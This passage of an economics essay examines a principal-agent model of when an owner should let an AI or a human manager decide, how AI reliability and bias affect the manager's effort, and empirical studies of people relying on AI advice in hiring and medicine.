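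With a cost of e²/2, the rule gives an exact minimum for α. The owner should let the manager decide only if

α > (1 − βE)/(2 − β − E).

This table gives the minimum for several values of E and β.

| AI reliability E | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The minimum rises with both β and E. It is never below 0.5, so with this cost the AI should always decide if the manager's favourite gives the owner less than half of her best payoff.

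The minimum is also higher than β in every cell of the table. When α and β are equal, as in Aghion and Tirole's simpler case with two serious applicants, the owner's gain from letting the AI decide instead of the manager is E(1 − α)²B, which is never negative. So with this cost of effort, she never has a reason to prefer the manager, however closely their interests agree. She could have a reason only if α and β differ or the manager's effort responds more strongly to incentives.

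### How strongly effort responds

To vary the response, Athey and colleagues use the cost e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), whose marginal cost is e^γ. The previous example is the case of γ = 1, in which a reward that is 10% higher raises effort by 10%. If γ is 0.5, the same increase in the reward raises effort by 21%. The ratio of the manager's efforts is

e_H/e_AI = ((1 − βE)/(1 − E))^(1/γ).

His own stake b cancels out because it raises both efforts in the same proportion. As long as neither effort reaches 1, who should decide depends only on α, β, E and γ.

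When α = β = 0.9 and E = 0.5, as before, the owner gains from letting the manager decide only if this makes the manager more than 12.5% likelier to be informed. The right to decide raises the manager's reward for research by 10%. That was not enough at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.5 his effort rises by 21%, from 0.25 to 0.3025. The owner now gets 0.621 if the manager decides and 0.6125 if the AI does, so the manager's stronger response to the reward is enough to reverse the owner's choice.

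The better choice can also switch from the human to the AI if the human's effort responds only weakly to his reward. At β = 0.2, having the right to decide raises his reward by 80%, which made him the better choice at γ = 1. But if γ is above about 5, even this increase raises his effort by less than 12.5%, and the AI should decide. He would work nearly as hard without the right, so the owner has little reason to give up control to motivate him.

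### Two corrections to the working paper

Athey and colleagues released the model as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in January 2020 and published a five-page version in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* the same year. The model set out above is from the working paper. Its general rule for allocating the right to decide is correct, but two of the expressions that follow the rule are wrong. The corrections below apply only to the working paper.

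The first error is that the working paper inverts the ratio of efforts for the cost e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), as if the manager worked less when he had the right to decide. At γ = 1, the inverted ratio reduces the rule for AI authority to 1 ≥ αβ. Since neither share can exceed 1, the AI would always get the right. But in the example with β = 0.2, the owner gets 0.86 when the manager decides and 0.725 when the AI does. With the correct ratio, γ must be high enough for the AI to get the right, whereas the working paper says that γ must not be too high.

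The second error concerns the case where γ, b and β are all 1. The working paper gives the owner's benefit from AI authority as (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B. The actual benefit is

(1 − α)E(1 − E)B.

The working paper's expression is the slope of this benefit with respect to E. The difference matters when E is above one half, where the slope is negative but the benefit is still positive. For instance, with B = 1, α = 0.6 and E = 0.8, the working paper's expression equals −0.24, which would suggest that the manager should decide, but the owner gains 0.064 by letting the AI decide.

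## When a more reliable AI lowers the principal's payoff

So far the owner has taken the AI's reliability as given and chosen only who decides. A firm can often choose the reliability too, by buying a better system or collecting more training data. Athey and colleagues show that the owner may not want the most reliable AI available, even though the AI costs nothing to run in the model, because the manager investigates less when the AI is more reliable.

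### The direct gain and the lost effort

Suppose the AI has the right to decide, so the owner's payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. A small increase in E changes it, per unit, by

(1 − αe)B − (1 − E)αB·|de/dE|.

The first term is the direct gain, which can't be negative. In the additional cases where the AI is informed, the owner gets B instead of the eαB she would have got on average from the manager. The second term is the loss from the manager's reduced effort. The owner needs his proposal only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, and she loses αB each time he has nothing to propose either.

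For example, let B = b = 1, α = 0.8 and the manager's disutility from effort be e²/2, so that his effort is 1 − E. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the owner's payoff would rise from 0.712 to 0.748 if his effort stayed at 0.8. But his effort falls to 0.7, which reduces her payoff by 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.056 to 0.692, less than the 0.712 she got with the less reliable AI.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also divides the effect of AI assistance into a direct boost to productivity and a reduction in effort, and likewise finds that the reduction can outweigh the boost when the AI is unreliable. That model has no contest over who decides, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the details of Aghion and Tirole's set-up, although its size does.

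### The conditions under which better is always better

Athey and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives two conditions, either of which guarantees that the owner prefers a more reliable AI. One is that α is low enough. The other is that

g′(e) / [g″(e)(1 − e)] ≤ 1

at every level of effort the manager might choose. Here g″(e) is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. If it rises steeply, he has little reason to change his effort when his reward changes.

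The proof starts from his effort condition, (1 − E)b = g′(e). Raising E by a small amount lowers the left side by b per unit, so his effort falls by b/g″(e). Multiplying this by 1 − E, and replacing (1 − E)b with g′(e), turns the lost effort in the owner's payoff into αB·g′(e)/g″(e). A better AI therefore doesn't hurt her as long as

α[e + g′(e)/g″(e)] ≤ 1.

If α is 1, the inequality is the same as the second condition in the proposition. A lower α makes the left side smaller, so the inequality is easier to satisfy. Athey and colleagues show that the second condition also covers the case in which the manager decides.

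The condition becomes much simpler with the power cost e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), because g′(e)/g″(e) is then e/γ. When the AI has the right to decide, a slightly better AI lowers the owner's payoff exactly when

e > γ / [α(1 + γ)].

So a more reliable AI can lower the owner's payoff only while the manager is still working hard. Either of two conditions rules this out at every level of reliability. The first is that α is at most γ/(1 + γ), which makes the limit on the right side at least 1, so no effort can exceed it. With γ = 1, this holds when the manager's favourite is worth at most half of the owner's best payoff. The second is that the manager's effort without any AI, b^(1/γ), is already below the limit, since an AI can only reduce that effort.

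The next table shows how strongly the owner's payoff depends on γ when α = 0.8 and b = B = 1. With these values, she gets 0.80 if she has no AI.

| γ | Effort above which a better AI hurts | Owner's lowest payoff | Reliability at the lowest payoff | Reliability needed to beat having no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
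| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | any |

A mediocre AI can reduce the owner's payoff by more than a quarter when the manager responds strongly to his reward (a low γ), but her payoff never falls when he responds weakly, as at γ = 4.

### A payoff that falls and then rises

Athey and colleagues work out the case where γ = 1, again with b = 1. When B = 1, the owner's payoff with AI authority is E + α(1 − E)². As E rises from 0, this payoff falls until E = 1 − 1/(2α), then rises, returning to its starting value at E = 2 − 1/α. At α = 0.8, these two values of E are 0.375 and 0.75.

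| AI reliability E | Manager's effort | Firm hires owner's favourite | Firm hires manager's favourite | Post stays empty | Owner's payoff, b = 1 | Owner's payoff, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.375 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
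| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

All columns except the last are for b = 1. Without an AI, the manager always finds someone, and the firm always fills the post but never with the owner's favourite. With an AI that is informed half the time, the firm hires her favourite in half of all cases. But it leaves the post empty in a quarter of cases, and the owner loses more from this than she gains from the better recruits.

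The last column is for a manager who cares less about the choice. Even without an AI, his effort is only 0.6, just under the limit of 0.625. Because he has less effort to cut, the owner's payoff rises with every improvement in the AI. She is still worse off than with the keener manager at every level of reliability in the table.

This pattern makes it hard to judge whether an AI is worth having from the effect of the next improvement. An owner who improved her AI's reliability from 0.5 to 0.6 would see her payoff rise and might conclude that the AI is worth having, even though her payoff would be higher without it. A firm that gives up on a weak system because its results got worse might have done better with a more reliable system than with none.

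Letting the manager decide reduces the damage if he would get little from the AI's choice, but it doesn't remove it. With B = b = 1 and γ = 1, the owner's payoff is then

α − βE(α − E),

which is below α, her payoff without the AI, whenever E is less than α. If E is 0.375 and β is 0.2, she gets 0.768 by letting the manager decide, compared with 0.688 if the AI decides and 0.80 without any AI. At β = 0.9, letting him decide makes the damage worse. She then gets only 0.657, because he leaves much of the search to the AI. Whoever decides, she should do without the AI unless its reliability is above 0.75.

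### Why agreement does not prevent the loss

The problem is worst when the owner and the manager have no conflict over whom to hire, meaning that α is 1 and the manager's favourite is as good for the owner as her own. In the quadratic example, the reliability needed to beat having no AI, 2 − 1/α, is then 1. Any imperfect AI therefore leaves her worse off, and at E = 0.5 her payoff falls from 1 to 0.75.

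The owner and the manager can agree completely about whom to hire and still disagree about how hard to look, because the manager bears the whole cost of the search while part of the benefit goes to the owner. When the manager decides how much to investigate, he weighs his own gain, (1 − E)b, against his cost and ignores the owner's gain, (1 − E)αB. As the AI improves, he investigates less, even though the effort he cuts was worth more to the two of them together than it cost him.

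Suppose that α and β are both 1. When E rises from 0 to 0.5, the owner loses 0.25 and the manager gains 0.125, so their combined payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.375. It could not fall if the manager chose his effort to maximise it. If he worked as hard as before, the firm would fill the post at least as often with a better AI. He would work less only if the effort he saved was worth more than what the two of them lost as a result.

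*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds the same gap in a different model. Even if the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, the firm usually wants the worker to put more effort into each project than the worker chooses to, and never less. Better training in what the AI can do would not close this gap, because the worker already judges the AI correctly.

### No AI or the best AI

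Athey and colleagues suggest that an owner with an imperfect AI may want to make it less reliable, to encourage the manager to work harder. Their own example supports a more drastic step. With power costs, the owner's payoff changes with E at the rate

B[1 − αe(1 + γ)/γ].

Since e falls as E rises, this rate can only increase. Her payoff may therefore fall and then rise, but it can never rise and then fall, so she does best either to use the best available AI as it is or to use none. If its reliability is 0.7 in the example with α = 0.8, she gets 0.772 from using it and 0.80 from doing without it. Reducing its reliability to 0.6 or 0.5 would give her less than either.

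There is an exception if the manager's stake is so large that he would investigate until certain even with some AI in place. If b is 1.25 and everything else in the quadratic example is unchanged, his effort stays at 1 until E reaches 0.2. Over that range, a better AI raises the owner's payoff from 0.80 to 0.84. After that his effort falls, and her payoff stays below 0.84 until E reaches 0.8. If the best AI she can buy has a reliability of 0.6, she would rather have one with a reliability of 0.2.

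The exception shows that a deliberately mediocre AI is justified only if the manager hardly reacts to improvements in the AI over some range, then reacts a great deal to further improvements. This pattern does not occur with a smooth power cost and a moderate stake, but it does when investigating at all has a fixed cost.

### A fixed cost of paying attention

A manager may have to either clear an afternoon, read the whole file and talk to the applicants, or not investigate at all. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school on Athey's work, describes a "sweet spot" in which an AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep people alert. Such a spot can exist when any investigation requires a fixed amount of effort. The following example is not in the working paper, but it uses the same payoffs.

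Suppose investigating costs the manager 0.16 and informs him with probability 0.8. If he doesn't investigate, he learns nothing. Let B = b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. When the AI decides, investigating brings him 0.8(1 − E), so he does it only if

0.8(1 − E) ≥ 0.16,

that is, if E is at most 0.8. (At exactly 0.8 he is indifferent, and the example assumes that he works.) Up to that point the owner gets E + (1 − E) × 0.8 × 0.9, which rises steadily to 0.944. Just beyond it he stops, and she gets only E. Her payoff drops from 0.944 to about 0.8 and doesn't recover until E itself reaches 0.944. Every AI between these two levels is worse for her than one with a reliability of 0.8.

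More generally, if investigating costs c and informs the manager with probability p, he stops investigating when E exceeds 1 − c/(pb), where b is his stake. The harmful range above that point has width αc/b when B is 1. A higher c relative to b makes him stop at a lower E and widens the range. Doubling his stake to 2 would move the range from 0.8–0.944 to 0.9–0.972.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* also has a case in which effort changes abruptly when the AI's reliability passes a threshold. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a similar choice, in which a person with the final decision can accept the AI's recommendation or solve the problem alone. Solving it lowers the person's payoff by a fixed amount, so the person accepts the recommendation whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus that amount as a fraction of the stakes. If the fraction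 is 5%, someone who would be right 90% of the time accepts an AI that is right 86% of the time. Having the right to decide doesn't prevent the person from relying on the less accurate AI when both want the same answer.

### Should the owner make the AI less reliable?

Suppose the owner in the fixed-cost example can use an AI with a reliability of 0.85. She could let it decide as it is, reduce its reliability to 0.8, or keep it at 0.85 and let the manager decide. With the last option, the manager's reward for being informed is 1 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.575, which is easily enough to make him investigate.

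| Arrangement | Does the manager investigate? | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at 0.8, AI decides | Yes | 0.944 | 0.400 |
| AI at 0.85, manager decides | Yes | 0.890 | 0.725 |
| AI at 0.85, AI decides | No | 0.850 | 0.425 |

The principal's payoff is highest with the less reliable AI. This AI finds her favourite slightly less often, but the manager covers most of the cases it misses. Using the AI fully gives her the lowest payoff of the three arrangements, although it looks best if one compares only the AI's reliability with the manager's.

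In this example, the principal doesn't need to know exactly when the manager would stop investigating, because she can leave a margin by choosing a less reliable AI. If investigating costs him 0.17 instead of 0.16, he stops when the AI's reliability is 0.8, and she gets only 0.8. With a reliability of 0.7, he keeps investigating at any cost up to 0.24, and she gets 0.916, which is still more than under human authority.

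Commitment is a more serious difficulty. Once the manager has investigated, the principal would like to run the better AI after all, because it would raise her payoff from 0.944 to 0.958. If the manager suspects that she will, he expects a reliability of 0.85 and doesn't investigate. This is the same problem as in the 1997 model, where the manager had no reason to believe an owner who promised to investigate less. The principal could commit credibly, at least for a while, by declining to buy the better AI, but not by keeping it in reserve and promising not to use it.

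Even an owner who can commit herself has a better option than making the AI less reliable. She can keep its reliability at 0.85 and assign the right to decide at random, so that the AI decides in 15 of every 17 vacancies and the manager in the other two. As long as the manager doesn't learn who will decide until after he has investigated, his average reward for being informed is exactly 0.2, just enough to keep him investigating. The owner gets 0.950 and the manager 0.425, so both do better than with the less reliable AI. The chance of getting his way motivates the manager, so the owner doesn't have to give up information from the AI to keep him working.

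This works only because the manager wants the right to decide. If β is above about 0.94, he is so content with the AI's choice that he would not investigate even if every decision were his. Random allocation then achieves nothing, and reducing the AI's reliability is the only one of these measures that keeps him working. The case for deliberate unreliability is therefore strongest where people and the AI want the same thing and people find checking tiresome.

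The owner's payoff also doesn't include the manager's. In the model he never quits, so she has no reason to care that he gets 0.725 under human authority and only 0.4 under the less reliable AI. If she has to compete for managers, she might be able to pay him less in exchange for the right to decide. Compared with the less reliable AI, human authority lowers her payoff by 0.054 and raises his by 0.325, so she does better with it if each unit of benefit to him is worth more than about 0.17 to her.

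Pay could also restore the manager's effort, but it may be expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues consider another way to motivate him, using an AI deliberately biased against his preferences.

The fixed-cost example shows that the most reliable AI isn't always the best one to use, but it is a weak reason to build a worse one. An owner could usually do as well or better by changing who decides. If she couldn't, she would have to explain to the people affected why she had held back a system that would have served some of them better. The harm could range from a slightly less profitable recruit in hiring to a missed diagnosis in medicine.

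### Why a nearly perfect AI escapes the problem

The owner needs the manager's research only when the AI has found nothing. If E is 0.95, that happens in 5% of cases, and even a manager who always had a candidate ready would add at most 0.05αB to her payoff. So as the AI improves, the most she can lose if he stops researching shrinks towards zero, while she gets EB from the AI whatever he does.

However the manager responds, the owner can't do worse with an AI whose reliability is at least αe₀ than with no AI. Here e₀ is the manager's effort when he works alone. When the AI decides, the owner gets at least EB, and without an AI she gets αe₀B. In the fixed-cost example αe₀ is 0.72, so even an AI in the harmful range between 0.8 and 0.944 is better than none. It is worse only than a slightly less reliable AI that would have kept the manager at work.

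The test also implies that a job is at risk only if the AI falls short of what a motivated person would achieve alone, after allowing for the difference in aims. Even an impressive AI can fall short in a job that people do nearly perfectly without help, whereas a modest one is good enough for a job they do badly.

### Hard diagnoses as a rough illustration

There are recent figures from medicine on what an AI and people can each do alone. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the same day. The system works through a simulated case in steps. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then chooses tests and revises its hypotheses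 as the results come in.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

If these percentages are taken, very roughly, as the model's probabilities, then E = 0.83 for the AI and e₀ = 0.36 for a physician working alone. The AI passes the test even if α is 1, since 0.83 is more than 0.36. A hospital would therefore be no worse off with the AI, however much the physicians' effort fell. If the physicians kept working as hard and were as likely to succeed where the AI failed as anywhere else, they would add about 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.06 to the hospital's payoff. For the emergency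 cases, they would add 0.20 × 0.47, or about 0.09.

If attention has a fixed cost, a less reliable version could be better, but only within a narrow range. With α = 1, this would require physicians to be willing to investigate alongside an AI with reliability above about 0.73 but not alongside one with reliability 0.83. On these figures, hard diagnosis lies on the rising part of the curve, where a better AI is worth having even if people respond by doing less.

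However, accuracy differs from E. In the model, an AI that hasn't learned the payoffs makes no recommendation, so everyone can tell that it hasn't learned them. MAI-DxO has to give a diagnosis in every case. As Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the page for the study's benchmark, a judge then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. So the system gave a wrong answer in the remaining 17% of the hard cases. If it had the right to decide, those answers would replace the physician's, and a wrong diagnosis can be much worse than none. The estimate that physicians could add 0.06 therefore assumes that someone can tell when the system has failed. A version that declined to answer when it was unsure would be closer to the model, but its E would depend on how sure it had to be before answering.

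The physicians' score doesn't measure e either. The manager's choice of e depends on how likely the AI is to overrule him. The physicians worked on the cases separately from the AI, so their scores can't show how much less they would investigate if it were there. The gap between 36% and 22% comes from access to references, not from a stronger reason to work. A physician who investigates as hard as possible may still fail to solve a very rare case, so a low score can reflect difficulty as well as low effort.

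The two groups of cases also differ in this respect. Physicians scored 47% on the emergency cases and would probably do better on routine ones, where e₀ may be close to 1. The AI therefore has to be better on routine cases before the owner can ignore its effect on people's effort. As EconoTimes notes, the study compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, so a hospital's real alternative to the AI may do better than 36% suggests.

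## Replacement, augmentation, unreliable and antagonistic AI

Athey and colleagues classify the AI an organisation might use by who has formal authority and by whether the owner would want a more reliable or less biased AI.

| | The AI has formal authority | The human has formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wants a better AI | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| The owner wants a worse AI | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

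One of their cases is a long-haul truck that can drive itself. A human driver may want to go too fast, or to pass through a friend's town for lunch. If the AI can choose well on nearly every road, the owner should let it decide and keep improving it until she no longer needs the driver. This is replacement AI, which must be almost always informed and have little bias.

Roadworks can produce a layout that the driver can handle but the AI can't. The owner then needs an alert driver, even if the AI normally decides. If the driver stops watching the road because he rarely has to take over, the owner may prefer an unreliable AI that hands over more often. The reliability condition and the fixed cost of attention derived earlier determine when this choice makes her better off. Recruiters may react similarly. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that experienced recruiters benefited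 from lower-quality AI.

Athey and colleagues expect unreliable AI where the human is poorly aligned with the owner, the AI is fairly strong and effort responds strongly to incentives. But poor alignment can also rule this type out, because under their Proposition 1 the owner always wants a better AI if α is low enough. She then has little use for the human's proposals. A high β is a more convincing reason to let the AI decide here. The right to decide would hardly make a driver more alert if he already wants to avoid a crash as much as the owner does.

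### An AI that assists without deciding

Augmentation AI suits cases where the AI is fairly weak, the human is well aligned with the owner, and improving the AI changes the human's effort only slightly. Stanford HAI gives the example of a system that ranks job or loan applications but leaves the decision to a person. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés.

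As an example, let α = 0.9, β = 0.2, b = 0.5, B = 1 and γ = 3, so that a 10% higher reward raises the manager's effort by only about 3%.

| AI reliability E | Effort, manager decides | Owner's payoff, manager decides | Effort, AI decides | Owner's payoff, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.794 | 0.714 | 0.794 | 0.714 |
| 0.3 | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.705 | 0.744 |
| 0.6 | 0.761 | 0.828 | 0.585 | 0.811 |
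| 0.9 | 0.743 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.933 |

When the manager decides, a better AI barely reduces his effort, because he would get little from its choice and his effort isn't very responsive. The owner therefore gains from every improvement in the AI. Once E exceeds about 0.75, she should let the AI decide. The same software then changes from augmentation AI to replacement AI, although the manager and the job are the same.

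The type of AI also affects what data the firm needs. Athey and colleagues suggest that replacement AI may require repeated experiments, whereas augmentation AI can rely more on records of past human decisions. A firm that wants an unreliable AI may go without extensive training data, and one that wants an antagonistic AI may look for data on outcomes that people dislike.

### Why a disliked recommendation raises effort

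Until now, an informed AI has always chosen the owner's favourite. Suppose it does so only with probability µ, and otherwise picks another applicant, worth ᾱB to the owner and β̄b to the manager, where ᾱ ≤ α and β̄ ≤ β.

If the AI decides, the manager's research still matters only when the AI has found nothing, so the bias doesn't affect his effort. If he decides, he follows the AI only when he has no candidate of his own. His effort then satisfies

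b[1 − E(µβ + (1 − µ)β̄)] = g′(e).

The less the manager likes the AI's choices on average, the more he gains from finding his own candidate. Athey and colleagues call an AI biased in this way antagonistic, though it only has to be a poor substitute for the manager's own research.

For example, let the cost of effort be e²/2, with B = 1, b = 0.6, α = β = 0.9 and E = 0.5. The biased AI never picks the owner's favourite (µ = 0). Its choice is worth 0.8 of the owner's best payoff and 0.1 of the manager's.

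| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Post stays empty | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased AI, manager decides | 0.57 | 0.215 | 0.685 | 0.192 |
| Unbiased AI, AI decides | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.635 | 0.315 |
| Unbiased AI, manager decides | 0.33 | 0.335 | 0.632 | 0.324 |
| No AI | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.180 |
| Biased AI, AI decides | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.535 | 0.075 |

The manager likes the unbiased AI's choice nearly as much as his own, so he leaves much of the search to it. With the biased AI he works almost as hard as he would alone, and the AI still fills half the vacancies for which he finds nobody. The owner does best with this arrangement, even though she never gets her favourite applicant. She couldn't do as well by making the unbiased AI less reliable. At any reliability below 0.5 she would get less than 0.635, whoever decided.

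As with a deliberately unreliable AI, though, she would find it hard to commit. Once the manager has done his research, switching to an unbiased recommendation would raise her payoff from 0.685 to 0.728, and he would welcome the change.

### How much bias the owner would choose

Athey and colleagues give a condition in a footnote for when it pays to introduce some bias under human authority. With a quadratic cost, a small amount of bias raises the manager's effort by E(β − β̄)b per unit. Each time this leads him to a candidate, the owner gets αB instead of the EB that she could expect from the AI. But when only the AI is informed, which happens with probability (1 − e)E, the bias costs her (1 − ᾱ)B. Substituting his effort without bias, (1 − Eβ)b, and dividing by EB, she gains if

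(β − β̄)b(α − E) > [1 − (1 − Eβ)b](1 − ᾱ).

The condition printed in the working paper has (1 − E)b instead of (1 − Eβ)b, and an extra α on the right side. (1 − E)b is the manager's effort when the AI decides, so it doesn't belong in a case where he decides himself. The extra α does not follow from the owner's payoff.

In the example, the left side is 0.192 and the right side is 0.134, or 0.126 in the printed version, so some bias benefits the owner under both versions. If the biased choice were worth 0.7 to her instead of 0.8, the right side would be 0.201, but only 0.189 in the printed version. The printed condition would then wrongly imply that a small bias raises her payoff, when it would lower it.

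Even the corrected condition applies only to a small first increase in bias. With a quadratic cost, each further increase is better for the owner than the one before, because a manager who works harder falls back on the AI less often. So as long as his effort stays below 1, she does best with either no bias or as much as possible. When the biased choice is worth 0.7 to her, a little bias lowers her payoff slightly, but full bias raises it from 0.632 to about 0.664.

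### An unbiased AI and a biased manager

An AI can also antagonise a manager by serving the owner better. Stanford HAI reports Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people who look like them. An AI trained on their past decisions would probably learn the same preference and keep them happy. To train an unbiased AI, the firm might have to experiment, for instance by adding candidates from historically black colleges and universities whom it had not considered before.

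Athey draws a dilemma from the example. If the managers still decide, the unbiased AI may motivate them to read all the applications so that they can make a case for someone who looks like them. They work harder, but towards the outcome the firm wanted to prevent. If the firm instead lets the AI overrule them, they lose their motivation.

For example, suppose that E = 0.5 and b = 0.6, as before, but the unbiased AI's choice is worth only 0.1 of the manager's best payoff, while an AI trained on his past decisions picks his favourite.

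| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Firm hires owner's favourite | Firm hires manager's favourite | Post stays empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies the manager, manager decides | 0.30 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| Unbiased AI, manager decides | 0.57 | 0.215 | 0.570 | 0.215 |
| Unbiased AI, AI decides | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.350 |

Replacing the copying AI nearly doubles the manager's effort, but his favourite still gets the job in 57% of cases. Letting the AI decide reduces this to 15% but leaves more posts empty. The owner should accept the empty posts if α is below about 0.68. An owner who counts discrimination as a serious loss will have a low α, so in the model she should let the AI overrule the manager.

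More effort by recruiters need not lead to more discrimination. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches, AI matching and both together on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and more deliberation made the results fairer. Athey's example, however, assumes that the AI is fairer than the recruiters.

A more basic problem is that a prejudiced manager may not need to investigate. If he mainly wants someone who looks like him, a glance at the applications may be enough to find a safe alternative, like the old friend in Aghion and Tirole's footnote. If hiring that person gives him half of his best payoff, his effort under human authority is 0.30 instead of 0.57, however much he dislikes the AI's choice.

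Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who starts with his own opinion. If the decision-maker disagrees with him, he investigates to persuade her. Giving him the right to decide can make him work less, since he no longer has anyone to persuade. A manager with a firm prejudice resembles this adviser more than he resembles the manager in Athey and colleagues' model, so the firm might get more research from him by making him justify his choice to someone else.

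### Would people comply, resent it or leave?

An antagonistic AI is better for the owner than an unbiased one only if the manager tries to avoid its recommendation but still accepts it when he finds nobody better. If he always rejects the recommendation, she gets 0.54 in the first example, the same as with no AI. If he accepts it but works no harder than he would with an unbiased AI, she gets 0.565. Both payoffs are lower than what she would get with the unbiased AI.

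Experiments suggest a danger that people will passively accept AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five résumés for a job. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Their choices differed significantly from the AI's only when it recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other, and even then they moved towards its recommendations. However, they had little reason to resist the AI, since they received a fixed payment and showed no racial preference without it.

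In one experiment, professionals often went against an AI, but no more often when it was discriminatory. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 people from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, whose pay depended on how well the applicants they chose performed. Participants chose the applicant whom the AI favoured only about 55% of the time, even when its overall grades for the two applicants differed by two points. The researchers interpret this as aversion to algorithms rather than blind reliance on them. Yet the discriminatory AI shifted participants' choices against women and Italians, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with the AI as without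 it. The experiment gave them all the available information about each applicant, so it could not show whether people would search harder for information if they disliked the AI.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants extracted emissions data from company reports with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort.

Some evidence suggests that a questionable recommendation can make people think harder. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin et al., 2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on complex cases for which the AI often gave poor advice. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the AI would have resulted in 31.8%. Physicians without AI chose optimally in 47.1% of decisions, which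 was not significantly different from the 56.3%. Of the 158 participants who left comments, seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the patient. This is only a hint of the effort mechanism, because so few participants reported it and the AI was mistaken, not biased against the physicians' own interests.

Resentment is harder to predict, and disagreement alone may not cause it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people facing dilemmas preferred an adviser that justified its recommendation by their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values favoured. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no sign that experts who had more often disagreed with an AI became less willing to accept its advice, although the comparison included only 55 experts.

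Unfairness may matter more than disagreement. In an experiment by Martin Abel, workers saw evaluation by AI as less fair than evaluation by people, and performance pay did not mitigate the adverse effects of AI evaluation. But Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues found that workers managed by AI accepted lower pay without losing motivation (*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*), and they call the evidence on AI management mixed. Neither experiment involved advice designed to displease the person receiving it.

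A manager can also quit, although the model rules this out. In the example, moving from an unbiased AI that decides to a biased AI under human authority raises the owner's payoff by 0.05 but lowers the manager's by about 0.12. If the manager could get 0.25 elsewhere, he would leave. If the owner had to compensate him in full, the bias would be worthwhile only if each unit of benefit to him cost her less than about 0.41. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) finds a similar limit in a model of how a firm passes information between workers. What the workers will accept restricts the firm's choices even if they make no mistakes and don't distrust the system.

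### Who pays for the bias

The owner's payoff does not include the effects on applicants. In the first example, in 21.5% of vacancies the job goes to the biased AI's choice and never to the applicant who is best for the firm. That person loses a job so that the manager will work harder. The firm also cannot hide the bias from the manager, because the bias motivates him only if he knows about it. So if the bias favours one race or sex, the firm is asking him to take part in discrimination he knows is deliberate.

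American law forbids this. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section bars employers from refusing to hire anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) also bars them from altering employment test results on these grounds, which could apply to an AI's scores. Title 42 generally makes an employment practice unlawful if one of these characteristics was a motivating factor, even if the employer also wanted to keep managers alert.

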